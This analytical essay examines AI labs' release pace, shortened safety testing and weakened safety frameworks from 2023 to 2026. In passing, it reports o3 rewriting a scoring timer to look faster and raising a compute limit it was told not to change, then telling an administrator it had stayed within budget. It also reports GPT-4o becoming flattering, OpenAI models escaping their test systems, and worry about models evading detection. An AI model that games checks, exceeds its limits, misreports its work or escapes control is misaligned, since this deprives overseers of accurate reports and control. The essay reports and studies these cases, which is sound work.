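From September 2024, OpenAI had two lines of leading models, the general-use GPT models and the "o" reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-5 combined them in August 2025. For the GPT line alone, the average gaps between releases are 237, 189 and 144 days, so the "o" line accounts for over a third of OpenAI's apparent acceleration.

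Companies could also produce better models faster once they began training reasoning models. Before then, a much better model usually required a new round of pretraining, which takes months on a very large cluster of chips. To make a reasoning model, a company takes a model it has already pretrained and gives it many problems whose answers a program can check, for example in mathematics and programming. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The company can repeat this reinforcement learning on the same base model with more problems and more computing power. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, only 15 days after it released the full version of o1. This method would probably have made launches more frequent even if every company had kept testing its models for as long as before.

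Judging by the models' names, each launch also tended to bring a smaller change. Anthropic took 119 days to go from Claude to Claude 2, another 237 to reach Claude 3, and another 444 to reach Claude 4, and it released intermediate versions during these longer gaps. OpenAI took almost 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Version numbers are marketing decisions, so a measure of ability is a better guide to how much models improved. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a software task that the model completes half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The time horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, a doubling time of about six months,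 and by a factor of 4.5 in the 8 months from o1 to GPT-5, a doubling time of under four months. On this measure, OpenAI's models were improving faster, so the company was not just dividing the same progress among more releases.

However, some new models in late 2025 were only small improvements. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model released that November, at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The uncertainty range for the newer model was 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

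When models change this little, repeating every test before every launch may be wasteful. METR tried to make one evaluation cover several future models by projecting the trend six months ahead and checking whether even unusually fast improvement would be dangerous. Its worst case for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too short to pose the dangers it was studying. Two months before that date, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours. The forecast was for a different company's models, and the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a safety margin can shrink quickly when a forecast replaces some of the testing.

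### How long the tests took

The usual baseline for testing time is the six months OpenAI spent working on GPT-4, but that period included research and revision as well as tests. Later reports count only the days that particular teams had for particular tests. Comparing the two exaggerates the decline in testing time, though the later test periods were short in their own right.

The first detailed account of rushed testing concerns GPT-4o. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through a new testing procedure to meet it. Testers compressed their evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. Three people described the events anonymously. One said, "We basically failed at the process," and recalled that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before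 anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch.

A member of the team responsible for the tests, however, told the newspaper that the week had been enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". He said his team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said he had agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners and pointed out that it had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work.

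The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because it allowed the tests to change what the company released, but it also shows that the release date was fixed. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that the tests missed a dangerous ability. Their complaint was about the precedent, since this was the first big chance to use the procedure. The representative seems to have partly agreed. He said his team was rethinking its whole approach and had told itself, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

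Nine months later, on 11 April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testing time had become shorter still. OpenAI released o3 five days after the story appeared. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, and that testing was less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 but had since sometimes been limited to less than a week. It also quotes a tester who thought that OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models became more powerful. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two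 months into testing. If that is right, a week would have been too short to find them with the methods of the time.

Eight is a good number of sources for such a story, but they were anonymous, and the public cannot tell how many of them worked on the same model. OpenAI and its testers published documents that support part of the sources' account. METR received GPT-4.5 only a week before its release in February 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR describing even that as a relatively short time. METR expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance.

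o3's schedule also shows why people inside and outside the company could describe the same tests so differently. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in December 2024 that safety testing of o3 was beginning. The release came 117 days later, which is almost four months. But OpenAI went on training the model in the meantime, and a tester who receives a nearly finished version in April has only the days that remain. The company could truthfully say that it had tested o3 for months, while some testers could truthfully say that they had less than a week.

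Another complaint was that many of the tests were not run on the released model. Testers often work with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched. According to the o3 system card, outside assessors received the final candidates as well as early versions.

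An incident two weeks later gave reason to doubt that assurance. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and a modest amount of extra training made the chatbot so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company admitted that its launch checks included no test for flattery, and that it had released the update although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. More time would not have helped much, since the testers had already noticed the problem and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable reactions from users.

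### Late and missing system cards

Some system cards came out weeks or months after the models they described. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a card. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. About three weeks after the launch, Google published a short document. Several outside experts found that it had too little detail to judge the tests, and it did not mention Google's own safety framework.

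OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a separate system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This reasoning has some merit, since OpenAI had published a card for the larger GPT-4.5 in February, and a weaker model may add little risk to what is already available. But GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at programming, and the reasoning left OpenAI to decide which of its models needed a card.

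Google's explanation is weaker. The label "experimental" described the company's plans for the product, but anyone could already use the model, including people who wanted to misuse it. Both cases show that companies were willing to launch before outsiders could check their tests, and that they could postpone documentation by relabeling a release. Neither case shows that a company skipped its tests.

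### Time, effort and thoroughness

The dispute over OpenAI's testing conflates calendar time, effort and thoroughness. Calendar time is the number of days from when testers receive a model to its launch. Effort is the work that people and machines do in those days. If ten people test one model for 60 days and forty people test the next for 7 days, calendar time falls by 88 percent, but human effort falls by only about half, from 600 person-days to 280. If the second team also runs automated tests around the clock, its total effort may be greater than the first team's. Thoroughness is the share of a model's dangerous abilities and behaviors that the tests would uncover, and it depends on whether anyone thought to look for them.

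City AM reports that OpenAI defended its testing effort in April 2025 by pointing to automated tools and to tests on near-final models. Automation can increase how much testing a team does in a day. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had AI agents attempt 170 tasks, many of which would take a person hours, with up to 32 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

Other testing work is harder to speed up. METR's staff read failed attempts by hand and found seven faulty tasks. Without those tasks, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also compared scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. OpenAI's Codex scaffold gave an estimate of under an hour, far below the result with METR's usual scaffold. Testing with only the Codex scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model's ability. In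 its two weeks of testing o3, METR used only simple scaffolds.

The length of a test matters most when testers find nothing. A single success shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but to rule the ability out, testers have to try hard enough that a determined user would be unlikely to do better, and a short test leaves this in doubt. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it harder to rule out an ability, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. OpenAI had promised to deal with this by making special versions of its models for tests of misuse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, complained in the Financial Times that the company had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model.

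Testers can still find a good deal in a short time. In its 15 days, METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts at one task. The model rewrote the timer so that its code would seem faster. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave o3 a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. OpenAI published both findings in the o3 system card, along with results from Pattern Labs, a security company that tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. The American and British safety institutes also tested o3 before release.

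Outside testing was broader by then than in early 2023. OpenAI says it began supporting independent evaluations of early checkpoints with GPT-4 and has since worked with a growing range of partners. METR's *Evaluation reports* suggests that the results also reached the public sooner. METR's report on GPT-4o came out 86 days after the launch, but its reports on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 came out on launch day.

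System cards also got longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 in March 2024 was about 40 pages, and its card for Claude 4 in May 2025 was about 120. Much of the added length came from tests that hardly existed two years earlier, such as checks for deception and sabotage. Page counts are a poor measure of effort and an even poorer measure of thoroughness, but judging by the later card's contents, Anthropic was doing at least as much testing as before.

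GPT-5 is the best evidence against a race to the bottom at OpenAI in which every launch gets less scrutiny than the last. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual, and that METR could do a more meaningful evaluation than with earlier models. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had trained the model, and METR (2025) reported that the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. These answers were assurances from the company, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that it had not verified them and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. Even so, four months after the Financial Times story, outside testing of OpenAI's most important launch of the year had improved.

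The newspaper reports are good evidence that the calendar time for some important tests at OpenAI fell sharply between 2023 and early 2025. The eight sources also said that less effort went into testing, but no figures were published to support this, and the growing number of outside testers suggests the opposite. Nobody has measured well how thorough the tests were. A model in 2025 could do far more than GPT-4, so tests could improve every year and still cover a smaller share of what might go wrong. There are no comparable inside accounts for Anthropic and Google, so it is unclear whether they behaved as OpenAI did.

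### Models in use before their release

The dates so far are for public releases, but a company can use a model itself long before selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees may use the model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. A long period of internal use can mean that the company is being careful or that it is keeping an advantage to itself.

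Anthropic waited to release the first Claude, and OpenAI waited to release GPT-4, out of caution. OpenAI announced o3 before releasing it and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, so outsiders at least knew it was coming. If every company had waited longer before each launch, the table of launches would show longer gaps, and most people would welcome that.

Stix and colleagues explain why a company in a race might delay releasing a model. If the model can do some of the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, its best use may be to build the next model. A company that is ahead can then extend its lead. Selling the model would bring in money but would also give rivals a chance to study it and use it in their own research. Competition could therefore lead a company to release fewer models while developing them faster, and someone who saw only a list of launches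 might mistake the slowdown for restraint.

Whether a delay before release reflects caution depends on what the company does with the model in the meantime. Careful companies test it, let outsiders join in the testing and limit how their own staff use it. A company that uses the model throughout its research from the first day has already accepted many of the risks, even if customers get it six months later. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about how closely companies examined models before using them internally. METR also had to guess when it projected OpenAI's progress in November 2025. It moved the starting point back by 60 days in case OpenAI had been using models of similar ability internally before the release.

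Testing before a public launch also has limits, because a model can escape its developer's control before any customer has seen it, as OpenAI's models did in the summer of 2026 when they broke out of their test systems. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place its safeguards for large-scale internal use. In June, after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had said that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less in tests, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Checking for this would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

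### The pace in late 2026

METR got much closer to such access at Anthropic a year after the period judged here, when its team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

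The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In this small way, competition made it harder for the public to judge the pace.

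By 2026, a table of launch dates like the one above would have missed part of the speed-up because it leaves out unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one sudden jump, but that including Anthropic's internal models made the acceleration much harder to deny.

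In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Testers given the same number of days as in 2025 would therefore have had a harder job.

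## Whether companies weakened their safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework from an AI company in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

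This growth is some of the best evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped other companies would copy its policy, and its two closest competitors adopted broadly similar ones within eight months. But METR had proposed the idea first, and governments also deserve part of the credit. The British government was promoting such policies in 2023, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in February 2025, when the Seoul commitments were due.

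The later versions of these frameworks are more informative than the number of frameworks, because companies wrote those versions after they had begun to learn what they would have to give up to keep their promises.

### How a framework works

A company first sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model could do something dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company then tests its models for that ability, for example by comparing how well novices plan such a project with and without the model's help.

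If a model reaches the threshold, the company must hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added much stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

The other steps matter because of the last one, the commitment to pause. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. By December 2025, METR had counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies worded these conditions loosely, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

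### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic revised its policy three times before the end of 2025. The table lists the main changes, with a judgement on whether each strengthened or weakened the policy. Most of the changes come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research | Stronger |
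| October 2024 | Adds written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with outside expert input | Stronger |
| October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three | Weaker |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now leads to more tests, and no longer to stricter safeguards automatically | Weaker |
| October 2024 | Lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Weaker |
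| October 2024 | Replaces tests chosen in advance with a duty to show that a model is well short of the threshold | Unclear |
| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the AI research threshold in two | Stronger |
| March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests before developing models at the current level | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Removes more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Weaker |

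Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after a small breach of its policy. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. It argued that the three-month deadline had forced its teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods.

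That is a reasonable argument, and the three-day delay did no harm. Anthropic also deserves credit for reporting its own lapses. But the company missed two requirements and then relaxed both in the new version, which extended the deadline and removed the specific margin. Outsiders can't rely much on rules that a company changes when it has trouble following them.

When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and activated ASL-3 in May. In February 2026, it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. Anthropic's reason for the change was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. This may be true, but the change also removed a commitment that Anthropic would have broken two months later.

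The timing of the May revision is even more awkward, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The threats that ASL-3 had to stop included insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights, but Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May it also excluded other sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

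Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it feared involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to cause than theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal a model. The second argument is better, because a single thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. It is unclear from the changelog whether Anthropic could have met the older standard by 22 May. If it could not, changing the policy let it avoid a launch delay that the older version would have required.

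### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its framework of December 2023 in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its framework of May 2024 twice in 2025.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adds formal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Stronger |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stops tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Weaker |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops a team effort to find risks not yet on the list | Weaker |
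| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adds a competitor clause | Weaker |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Replaces four risk levels with two, High and Critical | Unclear |
| Google, February 2025 | Recommends a level of security for each threshold and addresses models that deceive their developers | Stronger |
| Google, February 2025 | Makes its own adoption of the measures depend partly on other companies | Weaker |
| Google, September 2025 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stronger |
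| Google, September 2025 | Makes several thresholds less precise | Weaker |
| Google, September 2025 | Removes February's line about other companies but keeps related ones | Unclear |

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead of its safety framework. There is a case for this, since a persuasive chatbot is a different kind of danger from help with a biological weapon. The change also removed a possible obstacle to launching future models. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model whose risk remained "high" in any category after safeguards, whereas usage rules apply once a product is released. Persuasion was the category in which GPT-4o had scored highest, at the bottom of the "medium" range.

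The change in risk levels is harder to judge. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The older version also let OpenAI release a capable model once safeguards had reduced its risk, so the two rules may work the same way in practice. But the newer wording separates what a model can do from how dangerous it is to release. It also lets OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, and Stelling and colleagues point out that the leaders can do this without the company's Safety Advisory Group.

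Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another change missing from OpenAI's list of changes. The company no longer required tests on the special versions of its models that it had promised to make for misuse testing, except for models whose weights it planned to release.

Google's first framework committed it to less. If a model reached a threshold too early, Google would either put it on hold or add other protections. The September 2025 revision made the thresholds vaguer. In February, Google had defined one of them as accelerating AI progress to about twice its 2020–2024 rate, but in September it wrote only of "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one. Google had previously promised to update its safety arguments after launch, but now wrote that it might do so if it thought this necessary.

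xAI moved in the same direction that year. Its February 2025 draft included a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards, which was gone by August. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers became a statement that xAI might do so. Stelling and colleagues allow that changes like these can reflect learning, and that a company's private practice may be stricter than its public document. But neither xAI nor Google explained them, so readers had no way to tell an improvement from a retreat.

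At Anthropic and Google, most of the stronger provisions cover monitoring and documentation, while most of the weaker ones cover required actions and deadlines. Fixed deadlines and specific security requirements can delay a launch, whereas new thresholds and reports take work but rarely do. This pattern fits the view that companies kept the precautions that did little harm to business, but it would also appear if companies had at first been too confident about how precisely they could measure danger.

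### Clauses about competitors

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. It gave the example of a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would have to consult governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another company had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

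By October 2025, companies commonly considered risk relative to rivals' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, examined thirteen frameworks and found that at least six companies did so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions concerning rivals into their rules. Meta built a comparison with other models into its highest threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could then argue that its own was not essential. Microsoft compares its models with the tools available at the time, including models that anyone can download. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.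 A rival's new release can't shift that baseline, so rivals affect what OpenAI's rules require only if it invokes its exception.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound in a simple case. If anyone can already get certain dangerous instructions from a freely available model, a second company does little to protect the public by refusing to give them. But Williams and colleagues show that a company must make three difficult judgements before relying on this argument.

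Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, a company must show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models, and a rival's published test results may be incomplete or flattering. The company must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although companies keep many safeguards secret. Finally, it must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the total risk.

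That third judgement depends on the kind of harm. A second unsafe model could help a terrorist who doesn't know which model is the most dangerous, finds it hard to switch, or gets further by using both together. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot adds to it even if the first is just as bad. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because if each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping, releasing both nearly doubles the chance of an escape.

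OpenAI attached more conditions to its clause than Anthropic did. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce that it is lowering its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the rival's. The last condition would prevent OpenAI from leading a decline in safeguards, but it could still lower its own to just above the rival's level.

Even accurate judgements can add up to a bad result, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that each new model adds 5 percent to the risk from the most dangerous model already available, and that every company considers 5 percent acceptable. After 15 releases the risk would have more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though each release met its company's own standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together made thirteen major launches in 2025, and at that pace 15 releases would take about 14 months.

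The clauses create this danger, but Williams and colleagues do not report that any company had used one. Companies may also need some exception of this kind. If a framework has none and a careless rival takes most of the market, a careful company can lose its influence without making anyone safer.

Google's September 2025 revision shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has given up such a clause. In February, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, which on its own would be a move away from racing. But it kept the argument that some measures help society only if the whole industry adopts them, and it can still lower its security if other public models with similar abilities are less secure.

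Stelling and colleagues count consideration of competitors as something Google added in September, because the new version let it weigh marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model. They write that the earlier version had no such provision, but Williams and colleagues quote a line about other companies from the February version. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as such a provision. The February version made Google's own compliance depend on what rivals did, while the September version made its assessment of a model's danger depend on what rivals had released. The September provision is easier to defend, but a company can use it more often.

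### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that every earlier version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirements are now among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

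Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

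This is one of the closest matches to the 2023 forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that careful companies would loosen their rules or fall behind, and the company best known for caution gave up its most important rule and cited its rivals as the reason. But it was responding to a situation it only expected, which it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also had reasons that did not come directly from competition. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons, so the company could not call the risk low, but a longer laboratory study was inconclusive. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. The US government had lost interest in safety rules. The highest levels of security might also be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited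 the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Even the security problem involves rivals. A company could wait years for such protection to exist if it had no competitors to overtake it in the meantime. The rewrite also appeared the week the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over its limits on military use, but the text does not mention that dispute.

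Defenders of the change could point out that Anthropic's promise had never been absolute. Since October 2024, its competitor clause had let it lower the safeguards that would otherwise have triggered a pause. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that the company had presented the policy as unconditional and could have said plainly that it depended on what others did. The critic's argument is more convincing about how people understood the policy. The older exception also required Anthropic to identify a particular rival that lacked equivalent safeguards, and the new policy lets it proceed without doing so.

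Anthropic replaced the old clause with three promises about competitors. First, if it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Second, if it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can. Third, if a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

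These promises resemble a strategy for the assurance game, in which being careful is the best choice if the other side is careful too. But they don't commit Anthropic to a delay if its lead is small or if even one capable rival is careless. If Anthropic had four such rivals and were 80 percent sure that each was careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only about 41 percent (0.8⁴), which is far from strong evidence that they all were. The poor record of xAI suggests that the condition that every capable rival be careful would rarely be met.

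Other parts of the new policy are stronger. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress and leaves out important details. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to its rivals. An update in April gave the trust power over the choice of outside reviewers. These rules give the public more information about the risks Anthropic takes, although the company now promises less about which risks it will refuse.

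Anthropic clarified in another update that April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, and in November it did. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic delayed the general release of new frontier models because its systems for blocking misuse were not yet good enough. It also limited its own employees' use of one model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company postponed pretraining its next model until at least January.

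The delay is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic dropped the commitment so that it would never have to stop. The delay was costly, and Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. But a pause commitment is valuable because others can count on it beforehand. A rival deciding in October whether to slow down could not have known what Anthropic would do in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

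### What outside graders found

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, measured the frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

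The 54 percent figure is the most useful because it shows that companies could have tripled the median score by adopting commitments that at least one of them had already made. The low scores show how far the frameworks were from an ideal based on older industries, not that the frameworks had weakened, and one of the study's authors had led the work that defined the ideal. The team also scored only what companies had published, so a company that promised little would have scored badly even if it did a lot.

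The study gives some reason to doubt that competition alone kept standards low. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regarded as leading the field scored highest. Companies under less competitive pressure may find it easier to set higher standards. They may also be able to promise more because their weaker models are unlikely ever to trigger the promises.

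The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has graded companies several times in its AI Safety Index, so the grades could in principle show a trend.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

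Grades rose during 2025, when OpenAI, Google and xAI loosened parts of their frameworks, and fell for OpenAI and xAI in July 2026. The institute changed its indicators each time, and its review panel also changed, so a one-step change in grade means little. But if the reviewers had only become stricter in 2026, Anthropic's and Google's grades should have fallen too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. xAI's drop is probably too large to be explained by new criteria alone.

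The index is a poor measure of safety frameworks because they are only one of its six categories. Anthropic kept its C+ after dropping the pause commitment. A company that loses marks for weakening a commitment can make them up with better research or more openness.

The reviewers' written findings are more informative. In July 2026 they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". Many of the reviewers were already worried about catastrophic risk, and the institute campaigns for stricter controls, but the companies' own documents support much of the finding. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. Companies loosened their rules on pausing between 2023 and 2025, but the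 clearest removal of a pause commitment came in February 2026.

### When a framework changed a product

Twice in 2025, leading companies added safeguards because their frameworks called for them. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. In one trial, people with access to the model planned how to acquire a biological weapon about two and a half times as well as people without it.

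The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. In tests of an early version that year, Anthropic found that classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That version also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse slightly more ordinary requests. These are disadvantages for a company competing on price and speed, and Anthropic accepted them before any rival had. It later credited the policy with forcing it to develop the classifiers.

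OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability as a precaution. It added systems to monitor conversations about biology and suspended accounts whose users appeared to be seeking weapons. In August it applied the same classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

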